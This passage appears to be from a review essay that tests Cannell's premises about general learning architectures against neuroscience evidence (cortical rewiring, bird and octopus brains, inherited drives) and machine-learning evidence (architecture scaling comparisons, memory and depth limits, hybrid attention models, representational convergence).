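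Measurements of newborns suggest that the adult arrangement is not fully present at birth. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compares 475 infants, about two weeks old, with 30 blind and 50 sighted adults. The researchers measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together while the participants rested. In sighted adults, visual areas were more closely coupled to the areas for hearing, touch and movement than to the prefrontal cortex, which supports language and planning. Blind adults had the opposite pattern, and so did infants in the visual areas beyond the primary one. The infants' overall pattern for these areas correlated at 0.72 with that of blind adults and at 0.52 with that of sighted adults. Visual experience therefore seems to create part of the normal arrangement, although maturation that doesn't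 depend on vision could also explain some of the difference between infants and sighted adults.

The infants lacked the adults' more specific pairings, such as the one between language areas at the front and back of a blind person's brain. This fits Saccone, Tian and Bedny's argument in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent* (2024) that the same inherited connections can support different functions depending on experience. They think each region is still limited in what it can learn, because it can only work with the signals that reach it.

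Norman, Hartley and Thaler (2024), in *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults*, tested the effect of experience by teaching echolocation to 12 blind and 14 sighted adults. After 20 sessions over 10 weeks, echoes produced more activity in the primary visual cortex than before, across the blind and sighted participants together. This is evidence against the view that primary visual cortex handles only vision. But Makin and Krakauer's view predicts that training should have similar effects in blind and sighted people, since both groups have the same underlying structure. Every participant was trained, so the result would be more convincing if an untrained group had also been scanned twice.

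The dispute over the word "reorganisation" matters less to Cannell's premise about architecture than it might seem. If auditory cortex can process visual signals because it already performs a general operation, that supports his belief in a common learning algorithm. It gives less support to his belief that learning can find whatever wiring is needed, because every case depends on connections that genes or surgeons provided. Makin and Krakauer note that nobody knows what would have happened if the surgeons had sent visual signals to the prefrontal cortex, which differs more in structure from visual cortex than auditory cortex does. Children whose brains are damaged before or soon after birth also often recover poorly. If young cortex could take over any function, most of them would not have lifelong disabilities.

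### Intelligence that evolved separately

All of these experiments changed the input to one architecture. Cannell's fourth premise requires that different starting points lead to the same architecture, and to test that, researchers need animals that evolved intelligence separately. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. Their last common ancestor with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Yet some crows make tools, and octopuses can learn to open jars. Cannell argues that evolution built a similar general learning architecture in each of these lineages from different structures.

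Similar abilities are only weak evidence for Cannell's claim, because different structures can serve the same function. An insect's compound eye and a human eye both form images but are built on different plans. Octopus and human eyes evolved separately, yet both have a lens and a retina, so their structure converged as well as their function. To support Cannell's claim, intelligent brains would have to resemble each other as octopus and human eyes do, with similar circuits as well as similar abilities.

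Birds lack the six-layered cortex that covers most of a mammal's brain. Their pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals, consists largely of clusters of cells. It is also compact. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and has roughly 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium, about as many as in the cortex of a capuchin monkey, whose brain is more than three times as heavy.

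Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 examined how similar these forebrains are in their underlying biology. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared developing chicks, geckos and mice. In both birds and mammals, sensory signals pass through a comparable series of stations in the pallium. But the neurons at corresponding stations form at different times and in different parts of the embryonic brain, and their patterns of gene activity diverge early. The researchers concluded that birds and mammals evolved advanced sensory processing separately. This is evidence that the circuits converged, at least in the order of the main steps.

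Zaremba and colleagues compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*. The animals share most types of inhibitory neuron, which reduce the activity of other neurons. Excitatory neurons, which increase it, differ much more between the animals, except in regions related to the amygdala. The researchers also found that two bird regions with different positions in the brain have come to use many of the same genes, so similar cells can arise in different places within one animal.

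In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type. The inhibitory neurons again matched closely. The excitatory neurons varied, but those in one bird region resembled neurons in the deep layers of mammalian cortex.

Together the papers leave Cannell with a real case of convergence, but the two brains did not evolve entirely independently. Birds and mammals inherited the same inhibitory neurons, along with a thalamus and a dopamine reward system, which makes the convergence less surprising. The papers also describe only cells and connections, so they can't show whether both brains use the same learning algorithm.

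Octopuses are a better test because they inherited so little of this. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, which can control many of their own movements. Mammals have little like this. But the octopus's vertical lobe, which is important for memory, spreads its input over roughly 25 million tiny neurons, then gathers the results in far fewer large ones. Insects' learning centres and the vertebrate cerebellum have similar arrangements. Some of the same local circuits therefore seem to have evolved more than once, in nervous systems with very different overall plans.

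### Inherited drives

Brains are also Cannell's main evidence about objectives. He thinks an infant's learning depends mostly on predicting its input, seeking information and keeping options open. As the infant learns more, these general drives produce many of the specific things people appear to want. Byrnes thinks people inherit far more of those wants directly. He locates them in the hypothalamus and brainstem, older structures below the cortex that control hunger, among other things. He largely agrees with Cannell that the cortex is a general learning system.

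| Behaviour | Cannell's explanation | Byrnes's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking status | Children learn that other people's beliefs limit what they can do, so they try to influence those beliefs | An inherited drive |
| Play-fighting | Mainly a drive to keep options open, with some inherited skills | An inherited drive to play |
| Standing and grasping | General learning to control the body, perhaps with a slight inherited bias | Separate inherited drives |
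| Enjoying a view of a river | The view provides information | A simple inherited reaction to some visual patterns |
| Sexual attraction | Simple inherited detectors that become linked to learned concepts | Broadly the same |

Byrnes objects that a baby has no way to calculate empowerment, because what gives an animal more options depends on the situations it will meet later. In his example, a lock-picking kit may be useful in a city but is just extra weight on a remote mountain, so someone who doesn't know where they will be that afternoon can't tell whether carrying one will help, and a baby knows much less about its future. Arm-flapping is equally useless to newborn bats and humans, yet only the bats do it constantly. Byrnes infers that each species inherits a desire to practise the movements it will need.

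Cannell replies that a baby's estimate only has to use what the baby already knows. At first, that means finding out which signals move its limbs. A general drive for control would lead a bat to flap and a human to flail because their arms have different shapes. The same drive would later extend to parents, whose hidden beliefs affect what happens to the child. He also doubts that the brainstem has room for a separate reward for each of the enormous number of skills people can learn. His claim that learning to walk takes a human longer than a rat's entire life is wrong, since most babies walk at about a year and rats usually live for two or three. But human babies do need a long time and a great deal of practice to learn to walk.

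Cannell's reply works best for skills that bring benefits within seconds. Play-fighting is harder to explain because its benefits may come years later. Cannell describes his cat, which learned to run from his dog because the dog kept pinning it down and leaving it with few options. This explains why the cat runs, but not why it plays at all when it could keep its options open by sitting on a high shelf. Byrnes also notes that rats still play after surgeons have removed their cortex, which suggests that the desire to play doesn't depend on learning in the cortex.

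The evidence on status is less clear. Byrnes argues that people differ in how much they care about status, partly for genetic reasons, and that if they learned to want it only because it is useful to everyone, their interest wouldn't vary in that way. Cannell answers that genes could instead change the balance between curiosity and the drive for options. A more curious child might then care less about status without inheriting any specific attitude to it. The genetic evidence fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right.

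Byrnes and Cannell agree on more than these examples suggest. Both accept that young mice can flee from a bird-like shadow the first time they see one, which rules out learning from experience. When Byrnes proposed that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, Cannell said this sounded reasonable. Both also accept that sex is an exception to empowerment, and Cannell has written that the exceptions are "near exclusively related to sex". Byrnes adds raising children and helping relatives, and Cannell elsewhere accepts that altruism needs its own inherited foundations.

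The exceptions matter for the premise about shared objectives because they include care for others, which on both men's accounts would not have come from intelligence alone. Cannell wants AI to have this care, and he thinks researchers will have to work out how the brain produces it.

### Do people seek empowerment?

In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), Brändle and colleagues looked for a drive towards empowerment in human behaviour. They analysed how 29,493 people played *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them to make up to 720 other things. The game gives no points for most of these discoveries, so players have to decide for themselves what to try next.

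The researchers compared several explanations for the players' choices. One was that people pick the combinations most likely to produce something. Another was that they prefer combinations whose product will be useful for making many more things. This second preference is a form of empowerment, though simpler than the information measure that Klyubin and colleagues defined. It helped explain the players' choices even after the researchers accounted for the chance of success.

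The effect disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable objects. People who know that humans make tools can guess that creating a human will open up many further combinations, but they can't make that guess about a meaningless symbol. The players were therefore estimating empowerment from years of knowledge about the world, which babies don't have. Byrnes can accept this result, because he agrees that people learn to seek useful things. The purpose of the game is also to make new objects, so seeking objects with many uses may just be a good way to play it. The study shows that people pursue options when options help, but not whether they value options for their own sake.

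### What brains show about each premise

Brain experiments give good evidence that input affects what a learning system becomes. The ferret results would be very hard to explain if genes alone fixed the role of each cortical area. But the experiments all used cortex with much the same internal structure, so they don't measure how much a different architecture would have changed the outcome. They support the premise that architecture constrains learning weakly, but only for the range of architectures that evolution has produced.

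Bird brains partly support the premise that architectures converge, because their circuits resemble those of mammals despite a different layout and development. Octopuses are evidence against a stronger version of the premise, because they can solve problems with a nervous system organised largely around eight arms. Nobody has found an animal with human-level intelligence outside the primates, so the differences might shrink at higher levels of ability.

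The premise about objectives has the weakest support. Evolution selected all these animals for reproduction, yet their drives differ. Most octopuses live alone, while many crows form lasting pairs and feed their young for weeks. Both can be curious, which is consistent with Cannell's view that general learners benefit from exploring. But a crow's attachment to its partner and young comes from the way crows reproduce, and an octopus can solve a puzzle without any such attachment.

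## How much architecture changes what a trained network can do

Animals with different brains also have different senses, bodies and lives, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of architecture. But engineers can train two architectures on the same text with the same objective and compare the results. If Cannell is right that architecture constrains a system only weakly, two flexible architectures should develop much the same abilities given enough computation.

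### Fixed savings and growing savings

Researchers usually make these comparisons with the same scaling law that engineers use in architecture searches:

error = a + b × C^(−c)

Here C is the computation used in training, and a is the floor, the error that remains however large C is. The exponent c determines how quickly the error above the floor falls as C grows, and b is a constant.

Suppose a standard architecture has b = 1 and c = 0.10, with C again measured in multiples of a small test run. An architecture with a better constant, b = 0.9, needs about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the computation to reach the same error at any scale. An architecture with a better exponent, c = 0.11, needs C^(0.10/0.11) where the standard one needs C.

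| Computation with the standard architecture | Advantage of the better constant | Advantage of the better exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9× | 1.0× |
| 10,000 | 2.9× | 2.3× |
| 100,000,000 | 2.9× | 5.3× |

The standard architecture can match the one with the better constant by using 2.9 times as much compute at any scale. To match the one with the better exponent, it needs a multiple that grows with scale. It can catch up in both cases only because all three architectures have the same floor. Researchers often assume a shared floor when they fit these curves, and such fits can't reveal an architecture that would stop improving too early.

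### Comparisons at increasing scale

The best-known evidence that architecture matters little comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues varied the shape of transformers. A network with 6 very wide layers had an error within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. But making up a 3% difference takes about 80% more computation, because in their fits the error fell very slowly as computation increased, with an exponent of about 0.05 and no floor.

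Shape can matter more in other kinds of network. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built recurrent networks from units that resemble cortical neurons and have adjustable internal complexity. With a fixed number of parameters, performance dropped steeply if the network had only a few complex units or if its units were too simple. With more parameters, the best networks had both more units and more complex ones.

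*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), by Smith, Brock and colleagues, provides stronger support for Cannell. Smith's team trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images and then on ImageNet, where the best one classified 90.4% of the pictures correctly. Published vision transformers, which read a picture as a sequence of patches, had done about as well with comparable computation. Many researchers had believed that convolutional networks fall behind them when data is plentiful. A vision transformer has to learn most of the locality and weight sharing that a convolutional network starts with, but four billion images seem to have been enough to make up for that. However, the comparison covered only one task, which both architectures already did well.

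Tay, Dehghani and colleagues compared ten architectures in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) and found that the best one could change with scale. If the architectures had differed only in the constants of their scaling laws, and not in the exponents, the ranking would have stayed the same. However, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an influential estimate of how quickly training methods improve, treated changes in the exponent as negligible because including them barely improved the fit to published results.

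In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and LSTMs on the same kind of web text. An LSTM is an older recurrent network that carries a fixed-size memory from word to word. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach the same fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The researchers also built an early-style transformer without four later refinements, and its error fell with added computation at nearly the same rate as a modern transformer's.

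They then extrapolated to the amounts of computation developers used in 2023, and estimated a total improvement of about 3,360 times over the LSTM. Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data for a further factor of 3.7. Everything else they included accounts for a factor of only about 2.6.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer they trained had 29 million parameters. They also assumed the same floor for both architectures and left out newer LSTM variants, which might have narrowed the gap. But the measured part of the result agrees with a finding by Kaplan's team that LSTMs predict words near the start of a passage as well as transformers do but fall behind later. The transformer's advantage seems to come from using more of the earlier text. This would explain why replacing the way a transformer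 uses earlier text has a much larger effect than rearranging its layers, which changes little.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that changes within the transformer family can also improve the scaling exponent. They started training with a shallower network, then copied its middle layers partway through and trained the copies separately. They also rescaled the network's activity between blocks of layers and added back the output of an early block. At 10¹⁸ operations, a standard transformer needed 1.30 times as much computation to match this network, and at 10²⁰ operations, 1.55 times as much. Using a deeper transformer from the start gave a constant advantage of about 1.08 times.

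Chen and colleagues found that these gains depend on careful tuning. When they gave the network with the rescaling step the settings that worked best for a standard transformer, its improvement in the exponent disappeared. Earlier studies may have missed such effects because they tuned only one architecture. The team also trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times as much computation as the largest run used in the fits, and its error was slightly lower than predicted. They didn't train a standard transformer at that scale, so the estimated 1.8-fold advantage there is partly an extrapolation, as is the projected 2.7-fold advantage at 10²⁵ operations. Even if the projection is right, a developer with three times the computing budget could make up the difference using a standard transformer.

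Recurrence matters particularly for Cannell's argument, since he thought transformers had too little of it to reach AGI. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the benefit of running the same block of layers several times in each pass. They fitted an effective number of parameters:

effective parameters = N_once + r^0.46 × N_repeated

N_once is the number of parameters used once per pass, N_repeated is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of repeats. Running a block four times makes it worth about 1.9 separate blocks, but takes as much computation as running four. A 410-million-parameter model with four repeats therefore performs like an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion. It was still behind at about 20 times the largest amount of computation used in the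 fits.

Error on ordinary text may understate the value of repeating layers, though. Schwethelm and colleagues cite comparisons in which models with repeated layers predicted text less well than ordinary models that used the same computation, but did as well or better on reasoning tests. The value of repeating layers also depends on how much new data is available. When Chen and colleagues limited training to ten passes through the same 100 million tokens, the best number of repeats rose from about one to about seven as computation increased. Repeating layers then needed 2.2 times less computation than enlarging the model to reach the same error. This complicates Cannell's argument by elimination, which treats architecture and data as separate causes.

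### Limits on memory and depth

A network can have a low average error on ordinary text and still fail completely on a rare kind of task. The architecture causes some of these failures, and no amount of training would fix them.

One is the limit on a fixed-size memory, which can't hold more random information than it has bits. State-space models, like LSTMs, have such a memory and update it at each step. Wenhui Chen leads a different group from the one that studied model growth, and Wenhui Chen, Jianlin Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, express the limit as a load ratio:

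x = N × b / B

If a text contains N unrelated facts of b bits each and the network's memory holds B bits, the text contains x = Nb/B times as much information as the memory can hold. When x is greater than 1, the memory must lose at least a fraction 1 − 1/x of the information, averaged over the facts. For example, 4,000 random eight-bit codes contain 32,000 bits, so with a 16,000-bit memory, x is 2 and at least half the information is lost. A general bound then implies that the network will be wrong at least 37.5% of the time when it is later asked for a code chosen at random.

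The limit is less severe for facts that follow a pattern, because the network can compress them. It also applies only to what the network reads while working, since facts from training are stored in the weights. A transformer that looks back over a fixed number of words has a similar problem, because it loses everything before them.

In a test with very small networks, Wenhui Chen and colleagues gave a recurrent network a memory of 64 numbers and tested whether it could recall one of 128 eight-bit facts. It was wrong 99.4% of the time, about as often as random guessing would be. When they added one layer of full attention and trained for long enough, the errors almost disappeared. The added layer had its own growing memory, so the two networks didn't have equal resources. The recurrent network also failed long before the theoretical limit. The results implied that its 64 numbers held only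 about 0.39 useful bits each, enough for about three facts in total. The counting argument gives the best possible performance, and a trained network may fall far short of it.

The other limit comes from a transformer's fixed number of layers. Suppose the network reads a long list of swaps among five cups and has to give their final arrangement. It can do this with far fewer layers than swaps by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. A list of 1,000 swaps takes about 10 rounds, and a list of a million takes about 20. But the number of rounds keeps growing with the list, so a long enough list needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can carry out.

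Most computer scientists think no cleverer shortcut can handle arbitrary rearrangements of five objects in a fixed number of rounds, but this depends on an unproved conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using simple units that count their inputs. NC¹ allows the depth to grow slowly with the input, and includes the cup problem. Researchers have proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. If the conjecture is true, no such transformer can solve the cup problem in a single pass for lists of every length, though one could still solve it for every list up to some maximum length.

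When Wenhui Chen and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of up to 40 swaps, it was perfect at the training lengths but right only 3% of the time at 64 swaps. An LSTM was still perfect at 512 swaps. Combining 64 swaps in pairs takes six rounds, so eight layers should have been roughly enough, and the transformer probably failed because of the method it learned rather than the theoretical limit. Simple state-space models also failed despite having a recurrent memory, so performance depends on how each update can change that memory.

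Both limits become less strict when a model can write. The model could write down the arrangement after each swap and read it back, which would add the kind of loop Cannell expected to help. It could also write a short program to do the swaps, or save facts in a file and search it later. These methods take extra time and computation, and the file still has to be large enough to hold the facts. Wenhui Chen and colleagues acknowledge a 2026 study by Rawat and others, which found no consistent advantage for pure transformers or mixed designs once the models could reason in writing.

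This partly supports Cannell's view, because a network with a notebook and a computer can overcome weaknesses in its original design. But although the network learned to use the notebook, engineers had to provide it. The notebook is also part of the system's architecture, because it changes how the whole system stores and reads past input.

### Similar representations, different retrieval

Two networks might organise information similarly but differ in what they can do with it. Wenhui Chen and colleagues tested this on three families of public language models with 70 million to about 3 billion parameters. Pythia models are transformers, Mamba models are state-space models, and RWKV-4 models are another recurrent design with a fixed-size memory. All three families learned from the same text collection, the Pile, and split text into tokens the same way.

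The researchers first used 1,024 short texts to measure representational alignment, the similarity between two models' internal activity on the same inputs. Alignment between every pair of families rose with model size, reaching more than 0.7 on a scale where chance is about 0.01.

They then hid simple facts in passages from the Pile and asked each model to give one of them back exactly. In the main comparison, each passage was 1,900 tokens long and had 16 facts, with the requested one near the beginning. The largest models, with about 2.8 billion parameters, each took 200 of these tests:

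| Model family | Share of facts retrieved |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.345 |
| Mamba | 0.05 |
| RWKV-4 | 0.00 |

Before running the tests, the researchers predicted that Pythia would beat both Mamba and RWKV by at least 30 percentage points. It beat RWKV by 34.5 points, but Mamba by only 29.5. The researchers therefore committed to accepting the result of a repeat, then reran the deciding comparisons with 1,000 tests each. In the main comparison, Pythia now led Mamba by 32.0 points (margin of error 3.3) and RWKV by 36.5 (margin of error 3.0).

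The larger run makes a big difference between Pythia and Mamba almost certain, but the true difference may not be above 30 points, because the margin of error extends down to 28.7. Pythia's lead was also smaller in the other conditions, at 26.0 points with 32 facts and 18.7 with 64, and was between 14.0 and 15.9 points for models with about 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers therefore count their prediction as only partly confirmed. The three families ranked in the same order in all ten comparisons between models of similar size.

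The pattern of mistakes suggests that memory was the cause. A Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters retrieved 6.5% of facts from early in the passage and 32.6% from late in it, while the largest Pythia model retrieved early and late facts about equally well. But the counting limit can't explain Mamba's failure, because the largest Mamba model's memory holds about five million numbers, far more than 16 short facts require. Mamba hadn't learned to keep the facts in a form it could retrieve, which looks like an effect of the architectural prior.

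Similar representations did not predict similar performance. Across 74 pairs of models from different families, those with more similar representations tended to differ more in retrieval, with a rank correlation of 0.48, or 0.30 after controlling for model size. This is probably because both similarity and the retrieval gap grow as models improve, rather than because similar representations make abilities diverge. Small models of every kind retrieve almost nothing, so a gap between families can appear only once models get better.

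The comparison comes closer than most to holding data constant, but the teams that built these models also made their own choices about training, so Wenhui Chen and colleagues call the evidence observational. The models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and they were tested without written reasoning or tools. Even the best one failed about two-thirds of the time. Within those limits, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that data accounts for most differences between trained systems, because the families were trained on the same text and one could do something the others mostly couldn't.

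### The move to hybrid designs

Developers increasingly combine the two ways of handling past input, as in Qwen3.5. These hybrids use full attention in only some of their layers, and Wang and colleagues describe them as a mainstream choice for language models.

Wenhui Chen and colleagues examined 140 architectures released between July 2023 and May 2026 and classed 61 as hybrids in this sense. The median hybrid used full attention in one layer out of six, and 57% of hybrids used it in between one-twelfth and one-quarter of their layers. Kimi K3, a very large model released in July 2026, after the count ended, uses it in 24 of its 93 layers. The compressing layers vary much more, with at least sixteen designs among the models.

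The clustering is less striking than these numbers suggest, because the researchers chose the boundaries of the range after seeing the data. The range contains 3.4 times as many hybrids as expected under their simplest statistical comparison, but only about 1.45 times as many under the most demanding one. Developers also copy each other, and the count leaves out companies that keep their designs secret.

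Cost is the main rival explanation for the trend. For a million-token text, the entries stored by the attention layers take up about 305 gibibytes of memory in Llama 3.1 70B and about 23 in the hybrid Qwen3-Next-80B. A company that serves many long conversations at once would choose the hybrid if the two worked equally well. Wenhui Chen and colleagues accept that economics alone could explain the trend. DeepSeek-V3 also reduced this memory use, but it kept full attention in every layer and compressed the stored entries.

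Developers don't remove all full attention, though, likely partly because models are less capable without it. In one experiment, researchers converted Llama-3-8B into versions that kept different shares of its attention layers. The version with none scored 5.64 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following. The version with a quarter of the layers scored 6.74, the version with half scored 7.32, and the original scored 8.00. The versions with more attention also kept more of the original network, so attention may not account for the whole difference.

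The economic explanation is less of a problem for Cannell than for the idea that hybrids are simply more capable. He argued that architectures converge because every designer faces the same physical limits on computation, and the cost of storing and moving data is one of them. Hybrids are a modest example of that convergence. They also show a tension between his premises that architectures converge and that architecture hardly matters. Competition pushes designers towards the same architecture only if the choice affects cost or performance, so the more strongly they converge for this reason, the less plausible the second premise becomes.

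### Which rule a network infers

Architecture can affect what a network learns even when the network has plenty of memory and depth, because the same examples often fit more than one rule. Suppose a network learns to turn statements into questions from examples such as "The dog can swim" and "Can the dog swim?" It might learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules fit the examples, but they give different results for "The dog that has barked can swim", which the first rule turns into "Has the dog that barked can swim?"

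McCoy, Frank and Linzen used this kind of ambiguity in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (2020). They trained many networks on examples that fitted both a rule based on word order and a rule based on grammatical structure, then tested them on sentences where the rules disagreed. Every architectural feature they varied affected which rule the networks followed. Even LSTMs and GRUs, two similar recurrent designs, generalised differently. Only networks that processed sentences as trees consistently followed the grammatical rule, both in forming questions and in a second task about verb forms.

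The content of training data can matter much more than the amount. Suppose that, before training, an architecture favours the word-order rule over the grammatical rule by odds of 100 to 1. Even a million examples that fit both rules equally well would leave those odds unchanged. Now suppose that one example in ten contains an error. An example that fits only the grammatical rule is then nine times as likely under that rule as under the word-order rule, so three of them change the odds to about 7 to 1 in favour of the grammatical rule. This calculation is a simplification, because networks don't update odds exactly in this way.

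Later work found that architecture alone doesn't determine whether a network learns a rule based on word order or one based on grammatical structure. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues found that standard transformers, which had seemed to favour word order, could learn the grammatical rule if training continued long after they had mastered the training examples. Depth still mattered, since transformers of intermediate depth did best. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues compared several training objectives on data that fit both kinds of rule. Transformers trained to predict every word of the text consistently learned the grammatical rule, while those trained on some other objectives often did not.

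Earlier training on other text can have the same effect. Mueller, Frank and colleagues showed in *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) that transformers pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text favoured the grammatical rule after learning from ambiguous examples, while similar networks trained from scratch on the same examples did not. The pretrained networks had already been trained on many sentences in which a rule based on grammatical structure and one based on word order give different results. This gave them a preference that their architecture alone did not provide.

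## Whether different architectures learn the same internal representations

Wenhui Chen and colleagues found that language models from different families could organise information in similar ways and still differ greatly in what they retrieved. Cannell's premise about architecture predicts the similarity. If networks find their effective wiring by learning, those with different architectures should come to encode the same world in much the same way.

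A layer with 1,000 units encodes a photograph of a dog as a list of 1,000 numbers, one for the activity of each unit. To compare two networks, researchers check whether pictures with similar lists in one network also have similar lists in the other. For example, two networks represent a spaniel, a terrier and a tractor in similar ways if each gives the spaniel and the terrier similar lists and the tractor a very different one. Researchers can't compare the two networks' lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length and the twelfth unit in one network doesn't correspond to the twelfth unit in the other.

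### How researchers measure alignment

One common measure is mutual nearest neighbours. Take 1,024 pictures. For each one, write down the 10 other pictures whose lists of numbers are closest to its own in the first network, then do the same in the second. If 7 pictures appear in both sets of 10, the score for that picture is 0.7. The alignment between the networks is the average over all 1,024 pictures:

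alignment = average of (neighbours shared by both networks / 10)

If the networks' representations were unrelated, each neighbour in the first set would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of being in the second, so the score would be about 0.01. The score does not depend on how far away the neighbours are.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the similarities at once. Each network yields a table with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, in which each cell holds the similarity between two pictures. Researchers first shift each unit's activity so that it averages zero, then compare the two tables cell by cell:

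CKA = Σ(K × L) / √(ΣK² × ΣL²)

K and L are the values in matching cells, and the sums run over the whole table. The result is 1 if the tables are the same apart from their overall scale, and 0 if they are unrelated.

Either of these measures can be high while the other is low. Suppose half of the pictures show animals and half show vehicles, and both networks put the two groups far apart but arrange the pictures within each group in unrelated ways. CKA is then close to 1, because the gap between the groups dominates both tables, while the nearest-neighbour score is only about 0.02. Now suppose the pictures form 93 tight clusters of 11, such as breeds of dog and makes of car. If both networks form the same clusters but arrange the clusters in unrelated ways, the nearest-neighbour score is 1 and CKA can be close to zero.

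### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their objectives, data and kinds of input differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same world behind them.

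This would support Cannell's premise about architecture but fits less well with his conclusion that differences come mostly from data. If photographs and text lead to the same representation, even a large difference in data matters less as networks improve.

Some of the evidence predates the hypothesis. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another, with a simple trained connection between them. The combined network worked well, even though one original network had learned from photographs of objects and the other from photographs of places. Early layers were easier to swap than late ones.

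Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and tested each on 19 classification tasks. The networks that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while those that did badly varied more. However, 61 of the 78 were versions of ResNet, a convolutional design, and many of these were trained on artificial images. Architecture, objective and data varied together, so the comparison can't show which of them made the strong networks' representations similar.

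Huh and colleagues also compared image networks with language models. They gave the image networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, gave the language models the captions, and counted how many of each picture's nearest neighbours matched those of its caption. Better language models were more closely aligned with the image networks. The highest score was 0.16, about sixteen times the chance level, but the two kinds of network still shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions gave higher alignment, so part of the gap probably arises because captions leave out most of what a picture shows.

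They chose nearest neighbours after CKA had shown only a very weak trend. They reasoned, sensibly, that two networks can both be useful without agreeing on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. Still, researchers are more likely to find a trend when they choose a measure after seeing the results of another.

### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. The first is that few representations suit many tasks. A network that only needs to tell day from night can rely on average brightness, but brightness doesn't help it count people or read road signs. If one in ten possible representations suited each task, and the tasks were independent, only one in a thousand would suit three tasks.

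Another proposed cause is capacity. A small network may be unable to represent the best solution, so different small networks learn different, worse ones. Large networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, whatever their architecture. This closely resembles Cannell's idea of a "flexible enough" architecture.

The third is simplicity. A large network could encode the same information in many complicated ways, but training tends to favour simple solutions, and there are fewer of those.

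These causes apply only to systems that learn many tasks from rich data. Huh and colleagues accept that a network that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane. They also point out that AI researchers copy each other's methods and often aim for human-like performance, which would produce similar networks even if other kinds of intelligence were possible.

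They prove convergence for one idealised world. In it, a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments. The best solution gives two observations a and b a similarity of:

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

If two observations each occur 1% of the time and occur together 0.5% of the time, they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance, so the network represents them as very similar. Suppose every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and each picture or sentence identifies exactly one event. Pictures then coincide as often as the matching sentences do, so a network trained on the pictures and one trained on the sentences learn the same similarities.

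Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. "A dog" describes millions of photographs, and no photograph conveys exactly "I believe in the freedom of speech". But the idea roughly works for colours, which are easier to match. Huh and colleagues used the colours of nearby pixels in photographs to work out which colours are similar, and compared the result with two language models' representations of colour words. The photographs and the language models both gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

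Philosophers have questioned how much the alignment means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of different kinds of input align but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated, partly because the "reality" in the proof is a probability distribution over events, which isn't a representation that networks could converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't settle what a representation is about. For example, a unit that responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights might represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it might correctly represent "horse or dimly lit cow". Finding a matching unit in a second network wouldn't show which of these is true.

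### Which similarities survive correction

The choice of measure matters even more than Huh and colleagues thought. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

One reason is width, the number of units in a layer. For two layers of equal width whose units are all random and independent, CKA is roughly the number of units divided by the number of units plus the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, two completely unrelated networks would get these scores:

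| Units in each layer | CKA by chance | Nearest-neighbour score by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The units in a real network are correlated, which usually makes the chance score lower than this, but it still rises with width.

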